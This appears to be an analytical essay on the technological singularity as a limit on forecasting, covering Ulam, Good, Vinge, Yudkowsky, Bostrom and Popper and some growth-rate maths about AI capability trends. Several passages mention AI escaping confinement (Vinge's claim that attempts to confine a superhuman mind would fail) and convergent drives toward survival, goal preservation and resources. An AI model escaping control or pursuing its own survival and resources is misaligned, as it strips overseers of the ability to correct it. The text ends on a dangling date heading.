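# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction, and whether analysts can keep pace with frontier AI

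## What the singularity is said to hide

The technological singularity is a supposed transition in human history after which earlier models of human affairs stop working. Most writers associate it with the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, usually through artificial intelligence. Some define it by the speed of change, some by the new minds themselves, and some by the claim that nobody living before the transition can foresee what follows it. People who study AI for a living often complain that the technology moves too fast for anyone to know even its present state. The early texts on the singularity contain both this complaint and the claim that the future can't be foreseen, and later discussion has often confused the two.

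### From an obituary to an explosion

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary that Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a friend of Ulam's who died in February 1957, was a mathematician who helped to found game theory and the design of electronic computers. Ulam recalls a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, people could not go on living as they had before. Later writers often credit von Neumann with this wording, but it is Ulam's own, and he does not present it as a quotation. Ulam writes that the future would be different, but he does not say that it would be unforeseeable, and he does not mention thinking machines.

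A page later, Ulam writes that von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function from a region where it is known into neighbouring regions, and a singularity is a point that the procedure cannot reach. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they come close to what later writers had in mind, that past patterns can be extended only until the method fails. By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

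The British statistician I. J. Good made the link to machine intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine good enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In his better-known version, from 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

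The process behind such an explosion is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the systems that succeed them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* breaks it into three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first and chip production last. Delays are shortest in the software loop, where each round means training new models, and longest in chip production, which needs new factories. None of this is about whether people can predict what will happen, and Good himself forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

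### Vinge's wall

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made a limit on foresight part of the idea. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point that nobody could see through, any more than they could see into "the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. As evidence, he said that science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

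Ten years later, Vinge gave the full argument at a NASA symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He named several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected a break with the past because of an analogy with how humans differ from animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

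*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the magazine version of the same essay, describes the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, especially those who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it records what one group of practised extrapolators found, and someone with other methods or easier questions might have got further. Vinge himself got further in the same essay, predicting that governments could not stop the development, that attempts to confine a superhuman mind would fail, and that automation would take over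 higher and higher levels of work on the way. The weeks after the event were the only period for which he could offer nothing but analogies.

In the essay, Vinge quotes Ulam and then remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He refers here to Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had predicted an end to progress. Vinge reasoned that if nobody automated design work, it would become too complex for human designers and hardware improvement would level off. People would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further, so progress would end in what looked like a golden age.

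A glut differs from a wall in that the results already exist and anyone may inspect them, but people lack the time or capacity to absorb them. Vinge (2005) still kept the two apart in slides for a later talk, which list the notion that progress may become "incomprehensibly complex and rapid" (citing Ulam's obituary) among the things to compare with the singularity, alongside the printing press and agriculture. He treated the glut as what happens instead of superhuman intelligence, which seems too neat, because machines that produce results faster than people can absorb them would cause a glut whether or not progress later levelled off.

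### Three schools, one of them about prediction

By the 2000s, "singularity" had so many senses that people arguing about it meant different things. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted the discussion into three schools and counted himself in the third. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

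Yudkowsky's second school, the event horizon, is Vinge's. All progress so far has come from human brains, and once technology improves on them the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, knowing what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least that intelligent, so the future after its creation is "absolutely unpredictable". (Whether that follows is a long argument of its own.)

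The intelligence-explosion school traces back to I. J. Good. It argues that if intelligence produces technology and technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Proponents of the strong claim compare this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. They hold that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

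Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is someone who projects Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to say what 2099 will be like. That person contradicts both the event-horizon school, which holds that no such prediction is possible, and the intelligence-explosion school, which expects progress to outpace the old curve. Only the event-horizon school defines the singularity by unpredictability. The strong form of accelerating change is in effect a claim of unusually good foresight. An intelligence explosion would still be one whether it surprised everyone or went roughly as expected. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines the term as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more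 intelligent one, and his definition does not mention prediction.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives a longer list of nine meanings found in the literature, including a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis of complexity, and the moment when accelerating growth begins to slow. He too judged the major groupings to be accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the "prediction horizon". Under the last, he gave two causes of unpredictability, rapid change and the emergence of superhuman intelligence. These are different reasons for failing to foresee something, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other.

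### The two borrowed images

Part of the confusion comes from the metaphor. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The formula 1/*x*, for example, gives a value for every number except zero, and the values grow without limit close to zero. A formula can fail at a point simply because it doesn't describe its subject well there, so nothing dramatic need happen to the subject itself.

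The second image is the black hole, which really offers two images, an event horizon and a singularity. No light escapes from inside the event horizon, so an outside observer cannot see anything that happens there. The singularity is at the centre, where the equations themselves fail and, in the words of the physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's 1983 phrase about knotted space-time refers to the centre, while the opaque wall he described in 1993 sounds much more like the horizon.

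A horizon depends on where the observer stands. The short essay *The event horizon is near* points out that for someone falling in, it always appears to be further down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, raised the same point as an objection to defining the singularity by prediction. Under that definition, he wrote, the singularity would not occur for him if he found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however violent the change around him. He proposed calling that concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the change itself. He hoped the new name would make the concept less of an excuse to stop thinking.

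Vinge answered this objection the following year, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on his concept. Thirteen did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge agreed that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey. He denied that anything had to become infinite and explained the metaphor as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to take over. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, though he had no "killer argument" for it. He was ready to defend the milder claim that, once superhuman minds existed, progress would differ in kind from anything before it and people would be able to know less about it. In a message that Hanson passed on in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge also granted that a person who became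 greater than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which the flexible human mind had been able to accommodate.

### Prediction horizon and tracking lag

We can turn Bostrom's objection into a definition. A prediction horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can predict the answer to a given question before their expected error exceeds a stated tolerance. In symbols, let *e*(*F*, *Q*, *h*) be forecaster *F*'s expected error on question *Q* at a time *h* ahead. For a tolerance *ε*, the horizon is the largest *h* up to which that error stays at or below *ε*.

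The forecaster, the question, the distance and the tolerance for error all matter. A meteorologist cannot tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months from now, but can confidently answer a different question, whether next July there will be warmer than next January. Someone content to know a country's population within a tenth can look much further ahead than someone who needs it within a thousandth. More computing power may not help forecasters see further. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who writes that forecasts normally have a time frame beyond which things become "too misty to compute any more", because uncertainty builds up as one looks forward.

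Stated this way, the strong event-horizon claim is that no human forecaster can predict anything about the world after superintelligence to within a useful tolerance. One successful prediction would refute it. That prediction would not refute Vinge's mild version, which requires only that prediction horizons shorten on many questions.

Tracking lag is the delay between a change in what AI can do and an analyst's adequate knowledge of that change. An analyst here is anyone whose work is to describe or judge AI from evidence, such as an evaluator, academic, journalist or official. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, a character confuses this lag with the singularity, explaining Singularity as the time when change is so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". That is a failure to follow events as they happen,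 and it could occur even if every event had been foreseeable.

In AI, the lag mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Analysts learn about them largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Another common measure is the task time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and does not measure how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in April, and an outside evaluator publishes a careful test in June. A reader who relies on that test has a lag of five months, while the developer's staff may have known the result within days. Like the prediction horizon, the lag differs between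 observers, and it also depends on how much knowledge their purpose requires.

Outdated information and unpredictability can occur separately. An astronomer watching a stable star a thousand light years away sees it as it was a thousand years ago, but can still predict with confidence how bright it will look next year. A gambler at a roulette table sees every result at once and cannot predict the next. But a long lag does reduce how far ahead a forecaster can usefully predict. Suppose that a forecaster's predictions stay within tolerance for ten months after the date of the last good information. If that information is already four months old, only six months of usable foresight remain. If it is a year old, the forecaster cannot say within tolerance even what the best models can do today.

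## Arguments that greater minds and new knowledge cannot be predicted

The strong event-horizon claim needs better support than novelists' experience of getting stuck. Two general arguments might provide it. One is that people cannot foresee the choices of a mind better than their own. The other is that nobody can foresee a discovery without making it, which would limit foresight even if no machine ever outthought a human.

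### Predicting a better mind

Vinge ran into the problem early, as a writer of short stories. He had in mind a sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human with amplified intelligence, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell turned it down. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry from the explanatory website Arbital, reproduces Vinge's memory of the letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The usual reason is that an author who could work out what a far cleverer character would do would have to be that clever too. Written out as an argument about the future, it runs:

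1. Anyone who could always predict what a more capable mind would choose could make the same choices, and so would be as capable.
2. No human being is as capable as a superintelligent mind.
3. Therefore no human being can always predict what a superintelligent mind would choose.
4. Once superintelligent minds exist, what happens in the world will depend mainly on their choices.
5. Therefore no human being can predict what will happen in the world from then on.

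The second line is true by definition, so the first three depend on whether perfect prediction brings equal ability. Chess suits that claim well, because choosing moves is the only skill a player needs. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a blog post of 24 October 2008, Yudkowsky imagines facing a stronger opponent. If he could always predict the opponent's moves, he could play whatever the opponent would play in his position and be at least as strong. Exact prediction would take more than equal strength, because he would also have to foresee the opponent's oversights.

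The claim is weaker where doing something takes more than deciding to do it. A tennis coach may know where the champion will serve and still be unable to serve like that. Where machines are involved, the claim holds if "anyone" covers people together with their tools. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone with a copy of its program and hardware could in principle have found its next move by running the copy, but could also have used the copy to play as well as Deep Blue. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no mind could surprise them with a better move. *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same exception for domains that are very simple and closed.

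Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the argument into a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

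If perfect prediction does bring equal ability, the proof establishes that no person can predict every decision a smarter AI makes, but not how many they will get wrong. Suppose a club player can correctly name 95% of a grandmaster's moves. In a game of forty moves, the player will miss two on average and has only about a 13% chance of missing none. Two misses can easily lose a game, so the player may be clearly weaker than the grandmaster and still foresee nearly all of the grandmaster's moves. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction better than chance remains possible. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to AI and applies equally to a novice watching Kasparov, so chess is a good place to test the rest of the argument.

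### Knowing who will win but not how

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is very good at chess. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak to tell their moves apart, so in any position his best guess at the next move is the best move he can find himself, whichever of them is to play. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change the moves he predicts, but it does change how he expects the game to end. He puts more probability on the enormous class of final positions in which Kasparov has won than on draws or wins for Mr. G, and a win for Mr. G would be evidence against his belief.

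Yudkowsky's everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot tell which way the friend will go at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they start. Astronomers, by contrast, make precise forecasts of the solar system by starting from the positions of the planets and calculating forward step by step. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that anyone can predict the end of a process without being able to predict any of its intermediate steps.

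One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* replied that there is nothing strange about being able to predict an outcome but not the actions that produce it, because every thermostat works like this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows how warm the room will be, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. This seems right, and it explains why the pattern is so common. Drivers, chess masters and thermostats all act to cancel out disturbances that would otherwise change the outcome, and those same disturbances make their actions hard to predict.

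The Arbital entry *Vingean uncertainty* uses the term for the state of someone who, when thinking about a sufficiently intelligent program, becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions and more confident of their final outcome. It distinguishes this state from plain ignorance with a thought experiment. A weak player facing Deep Blue sees 20 legal moves and, having no idea which is best, gives each a probability of 5%. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that moves given 5% turn up about one time in twenty. The thought experiment then replaces Deep Blue with "RandomBlue", a program that picks each move at random using the player's own probabilities. In every position, the player's forecast is the same for both opponents, yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

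If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the player should suspect that the move is stronger than it looks and become more pessimistic about winning. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad random draw, so the player can become more optimistic.

There is a puzzle in this. Probability theory lets the player multiply the chances of successive moves to get the chance of a whole game:

P(game) = P(move 1) × P(move 2, given move 1) × P(move 3, given moves 1 and 2) × …

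Adding up the probabilities of all the games that Deep Blue wins should then give its chance of winning. If the forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue agree in every position, their chances of winning must agree too. According to the entry, no human can do this sum because there are far too many possible games. The player holds two beliefs that a mind with unlimited computing power would recognize as inconsistent. The belief about the result is better because it uses what the player knows about Deep Blue's strength and aim, which the 5% forecasts leave out.

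How confidently the winner can be predicted depends on the gap in skill between the players. *Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue won its 1997 match by only 3.5 points to 2.5. It won two games, lost one and drew three, so someone who had predicted a computer win in every game would have been wrong about four of the six.

### From the chessboard to the world

An outcome can therefore be predictable even if it depends entirely on choices that nobody can predict, provided that whoever makes them is pursuing a known goal and is capable of reaching it. These conditions are hard to meet. Yudkowsky could predict that he would arrive at the airport because he knew that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, and that his friend knew the city and could plan well enough to get him there. In chess, the rules set the players' aims, and years of results show how strong the players are. A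 forecaster would not know a superintelligence's aims or have a record of its past results.

How well a greater mind can be predicted also depends on the setting in which it acts. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice can be sure of this because the program can do so little outside the game. A superintelligence that could act through computer networks, factories and the people it dealt with would have no such obvious limit, so forecasters would find it much harder to rule out strategies.

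Even a very capable mind might often fail to achieve its goals. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that the complexity of the environment puts fundamental limits on prediction, and therefore on intelligence. If they are right, predicting that a mind will get what it wants is much riskier when it is trying to steer an economy than when it is playing chess. If two superintelligences want incompatible things, at least one of them will fail, and a person who cannot tell which is stronger cannot predict which will prevail.

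A forecast of the outcome can also leave out what matters to other people. The passenger knows that the car will reach the airport, but someone who lives along the way would rather know whether it will come down their street, and how fast. A forecaster who predicts that Kasparov will win has no idea which pieces will still be on the board, because the game could end in a vast number of positions. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that a superintelligence would achieve its aim without knowing anything about what would happen to everyone else in the meantime.

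### When nobody knows the goals

The fullest early discussion of these problems took place in 1998, in comments on Vinge's concept that Hanson collected and in the two-week open mailing list debate that followed. In a comment titled "Singularity and Predictability", Bostrom separated three ideas that Vinge seemed to combine: very rapid change, superintelligence and unpredictability. He thought that the first two could be true and the third false. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that nobody can have knowledge of the world after the singularity, not just that people know little about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

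Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start a wave of colonisation that would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic reasoning to explain part of their behaviour. He suggested that people could work out the rest from values. Humans would create or become the first superintelligences, so they could influence what those superintelligences valued. The superintelligences' technology would then let them reshape the world to match those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and ask what kind of world would realise each of them most fully. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once events were on a track towards one of these worlds, they would continue to its end.

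Bostrom saw that this would still leave a lot unknown. Someone might know that the future will contain as much pleasure as possible without being able to calculate which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or imagine what living in that world would be like. The hypothesis also depends heavily on the builders getting the values they intend. Bostrom granted that they might make a serious mistake, but he reasoned as if they had not.

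By the time of Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, he no longer relied on it alone. The paper defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This rules out one easy way of predicting, which is to assume that a sufficiently intelligent mind will want what wise people want. In its place, Bostrom describes three ways of predicting what such a mind will be after:

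- **Design.** If programmers can build a system that stably pursues the goal they give it, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. They may be able to do so before the system exists, from what they know about its builders.
- **Inheritance.** A mind that engineers copy from a human brain may keep that person's motives, even after they enhance it. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later changes could corrupt them.
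- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to achieve something in the future will usually do better if it survives until then, keeps the same goal, thinks better and has more technology and resources.

Only the last of these works when people know nothing about the final goal. It also reverses the argument from greater intelligence. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it, so this kind of prediction should improve as the agent's abilities grow. *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to a machine. People who found a huge alien device could recognise its metal pipes as a good, lasting solution to some mechanical problem and its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical power. They could conclude that something very intelligent had built it, even if they had no idea what it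 was for.

But in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher concludes that sub-goals make a superintelligence "slightly more predictable", which seems about right. A forecaster who knows that an agent will want resources still doesn't know which ones it will take or what it will do with them. Predicting sub-goals also requires some assumption about which final goals are likely. For every goal that an agent would serve by surviving, someone can invent another that it would serve by shutting itself down. If all conceivable goals were equally probable, it is not obvious that an agent would be more likely to seek survival than shutdown.

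### Goldfish, insects and people

Vinge argued for unpredictability mainly by analogy, saying that posthumans would be to people as people are to goldfish. In his comment, Hanson objected that a lesser mind is not always unable to understand a greater one. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and can reason about minds in the abstract, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of minds much greater than their own. He added that a group of people can understand and manage things too complex for any one member. He saw no sharp horizon in the future, only the usual "fog of possibilities".

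In the debate that followed, Hal Finney, a regular on the mailing list, granted that posthumans might be as far above people as people are above insects. Insects have no understanding in the human sense, but their behaviour embodies a rough model of the world that, for their purposes, works quite well for dealing with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the simple things about posthumans that mattered to them, while missing almost everything else.

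Another participant, Damien Sullivan, went further than Hanson. He argued that because people can carry out any computation step by step, a broad-minded human with enough time and data could understand anything a superior mind could. He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold. Understanding may still come too late to help with prediction. A person who needs fifty years to follow a superior mind's explanation cannot use it to forecast what that mind will do next week.

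In his replies, Vinge moved somewhat towards his critics' view. He had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might not be much deeper than a human being. It would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, making decisions from vast amounts of information that other parts of the mind had already sorted. Hanson wrote afterwards that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he found the milder claim hard to object to.

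### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The argument from new knowledge needs no superior minds. The philosopher Karl Popper gave its best-known version in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was the belief that history obeys laws of development from which scholars can work out its future course. The core of his argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
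2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise. In support of the second, Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because working out a future discovery would mean already having made it.

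Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

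Simple logic supports part of this argument. Nobody can know what is false, so a forecaster who knows today that they will know *p* tomorrow can work out today that *p* is true. Nobody can therefore know, of a particular fact, that they will first learn it tomorrow. But a forecaster can know today that they will learn some new fact tomorrow, without knowing which. They can also know that they will learn tomorrow whether *p* is true. On the eve of an election count, for example, everyone knows that they will learn the next day whether a given candidate has won.

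Much the same holds for probabilities. Suppose that a doctor gives a new drug a 30% chance of working, and that a trial will settle the question next month. The doctor's estimate has a 30% chance of rising by 70 points, to 100%, and a 70% chance of falling by 30 points, to zero, so the average change is zero. But the average size of the change is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30, or 42 points. The doctor doesn't know which way the evidence will point, but knows that it will be informative.

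Popper's argument also applies only to people predicting their own discoveries. A teacher can often predict exactly what a class will know by Friday because the teacher already knows it. Similarly, a superintelligence might be able to predict the next century of human science.

### Rates, limits and consequences

Even if forecasters cannot know what future discoveries will be, they can try to forecast how quickly they will come. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, puts the doubling time of scientific knowledge at 10 to 20 years, a figure that does not indicate what the new knowledge will be about. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, uses historical trends to suggest that the world economy may switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half, but he does not name the inventions that would cause the switch.

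Popper insisted that a trend is not a law. A trend may last for centuries and then change within a decade when the conditions behind it change. The blog post *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies his criticism to Ray Kurzweil and other futurists, who treat exponential curves as laws of development and present their forecasts as science. Popper's argument about new knowledge also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend the event horizon, because the arrival of superintelligence itself depends on discoveries that nobody has made. If new knowledge makes the world after the singularity unpredictable, it must also count against Vinge's confidence that the singularity would come between 2005 and 2030.

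Another answer is to forecast limits. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 exchange, argued that the laws of physics and mathematics constrain any future technology, including one that a superintelligence designs. Einstein's theory of 1905 gives good reason to think nobody will ever send a signal faster than light. People can also find new limits in old theories. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Nielsen's examples persuaded Vinge that some clear goals are unattainable, although he had once suggested that after the singularity any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable.

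Limits are only as reliable as the theories behind them, though, and they can rule out some outcomes without showing which of the others will happen. Nielsen himself doubted that they would help much in predicting how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

People can also forecast the consequences of a discovery without knowing how it works. MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet could have said that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took ten people. His listener could have started planning longer trade routes without either of them inventing anything. Similarly, an economist today can estimate what very cheap electricity storage would do to power prices without knowing how to build it. Popper allowed for such forecasts, writing that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction and was compatible with predicting that certain developments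 will take place under certain conditions.

This kind of forecast usually lacks a date. When President Kennedy committed the United States in May 1961 to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, NASA had not yet decided how to do it. It chose its method in 1962 and landed in 1969, so anyone who had trusted the engineers to find a way would have been right. Someone who put the same trust in the American campaign against cancer that began in 1971 would still be waiting for a general cure. Both efforts had a clear goal and able people, but one problem was much harder than the other, and nobody knows how hard a real discovery will be until somebody has made it.

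The same gap affects predictions about superior minds. Even if forecasters knew a superintelligence's exact goals, they could not always tell whether those goals were achievable, let alone how long achieving them would take. Past rates of discovery offer some guide to timing, but they come from research done by people. Forecasters need a reason to think that those rates will still apply once machines take over the research.

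## What accelerating growth does to a forecast

Every forecast that extends a past rate of progress rests on an assumption about how that rate will behave. The simplest is that it stays constant, which gives exponential growth. If a quantity *x* starts at *x*₀ and grows at a constant rate *g*, its size after a time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · e^(*gt*)

A quantity growing at a constant rate *g* has a doubling time of ln 2 / *g*, or roughly 0.69 / *g*. A savings account that pays 7% a year doubles about every ten years, whether it holds a hundred pounds or a million.

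### Why the steep part always seems just ahead

On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks almost flat for a long way and then rises steeply. The position of the bend depends only on where the graph stops, so the bend does not mark an event. A quantity growing at a constant rate *g* multiplies by e^(*gs*) over any period of length *s*, whatever the starting date. If something doubles every year, the latest year always accounts for half the height of the graph, and the next year will always add as much as the whole of the past.

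In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), part of his online book *The Technium*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the singularity is a "phantom" that appears whenever someone looks back on exponential growth. He discusses a chart by Ray Kurzweil on which major events in world history arrive faster and faster, in a straight line that heads for a singularity. The chart stopped about thirty years before Kelly was writing. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the present, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly argues that people would have seen the same thing at almost any point along the line, such as in 1800 or when the first cities appeared.

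*The Singularity Is Always Near* is right that an exponential curve has no special point, but something outside the curve can still make one point matter more than the others. A bath whose water doubles every minute overflows once the water reaches the rim, though nothing in the water's growth marks that minute. The moment when machines become as good as people at designing machines might matter in the same way, even if their abilities had grown at a constant rate. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that his metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity.

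Kelly also confuses two kinds of growth. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, not when both axes are, as he writes. When both are logarithmic and the horizontal axis counts the time left until some chosen date, a straight rising line means that the quantity is growing faster than exponentially and will be infinite on that date. Kelly's complaint is partly justified here too, because whoever draws the graph chooses the date. If they count back from the present, a straight rising line will always put the infinity in the present.

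Even when growth is only exponential, a faster rate shortens the prediction horizon. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the growth rate *g* is 10% too low, and the forecaster will tolerate being wrong by a factor of two. After a time *h*, the true value exceeds the forecast by a factor of e^(0.1*gh*), which reaches two after ten doubling times. That is 70 months for something that doubles every seven months, and 36 months for something that doubles every 3.6 months. With the same 10% error, the forecaster can see ten doublings ahead in both cases, but the shorter horizon in months matters because parliaments, budgets and degree courses run on calendar time.

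### When the growth rate itself rises

In an intelligence explosion, the growth rate would itself rise. A simple equation for growth of this kind is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^(1+*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. In proportion to its size, *x* then grows at the rate *g* = *a* · *x*^*b*. If *b* is zero, that rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, the rate rises as *x* does. At *b* = 0.1, for example, each doubling of *x* raises it by about 7%. Gathering the *x* terms on one side and integrating gives

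1/*x*^*b* = 1/*x*₀^*b* − *a* · *b* · *t*

The right-hand side falls steadily, and when it reaches zero, *x* is infinite. That happens at *t* = 1/(*a* · *b* · *x*₀^*b*). Since *a* · *x*₀^*b* is simply the growth rate at the start, the time until infinity is

*t*∞ = 1 / (*b* · *g*)

A quantity can double infinitely many times in a finite period if each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. At *b* = 0.1, each takes about 7% less. The doubling times then have a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to one.

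*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the doubling time for METR's task time horizon, which is 3.6 months. That makes the present growth rate 0.69/3.6, or about 0.193 a month. The table shows what follows for several values of *b*, which are illustrations and not estimates from data on AI.

| *b* | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Time until infinity |
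|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | never |
| 0.1 | 3.4-fold | 14-fold | 52 months |
| 0.2 | 3.7-fold | 22-fold | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 5.6-fold | already infinite | 10 months |

The date at which the curve reaches infinity depends almost wholly on *b*. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the time left, yet after six months the curves for 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are still within a fifth of one another. Measurements of AI are much too rough to detect a difference that small. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for one model's task time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. With half a year of such data, an analyst could hardly tell a curve that reaches infinity in about two years from one that never does. *b* may also be negative, if each advance makes the next one harder to find. At −0.1, a year's growth would be eightfold instead of tenfold, and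 the curve would never reach infinity.

### Friday 13 November 2026

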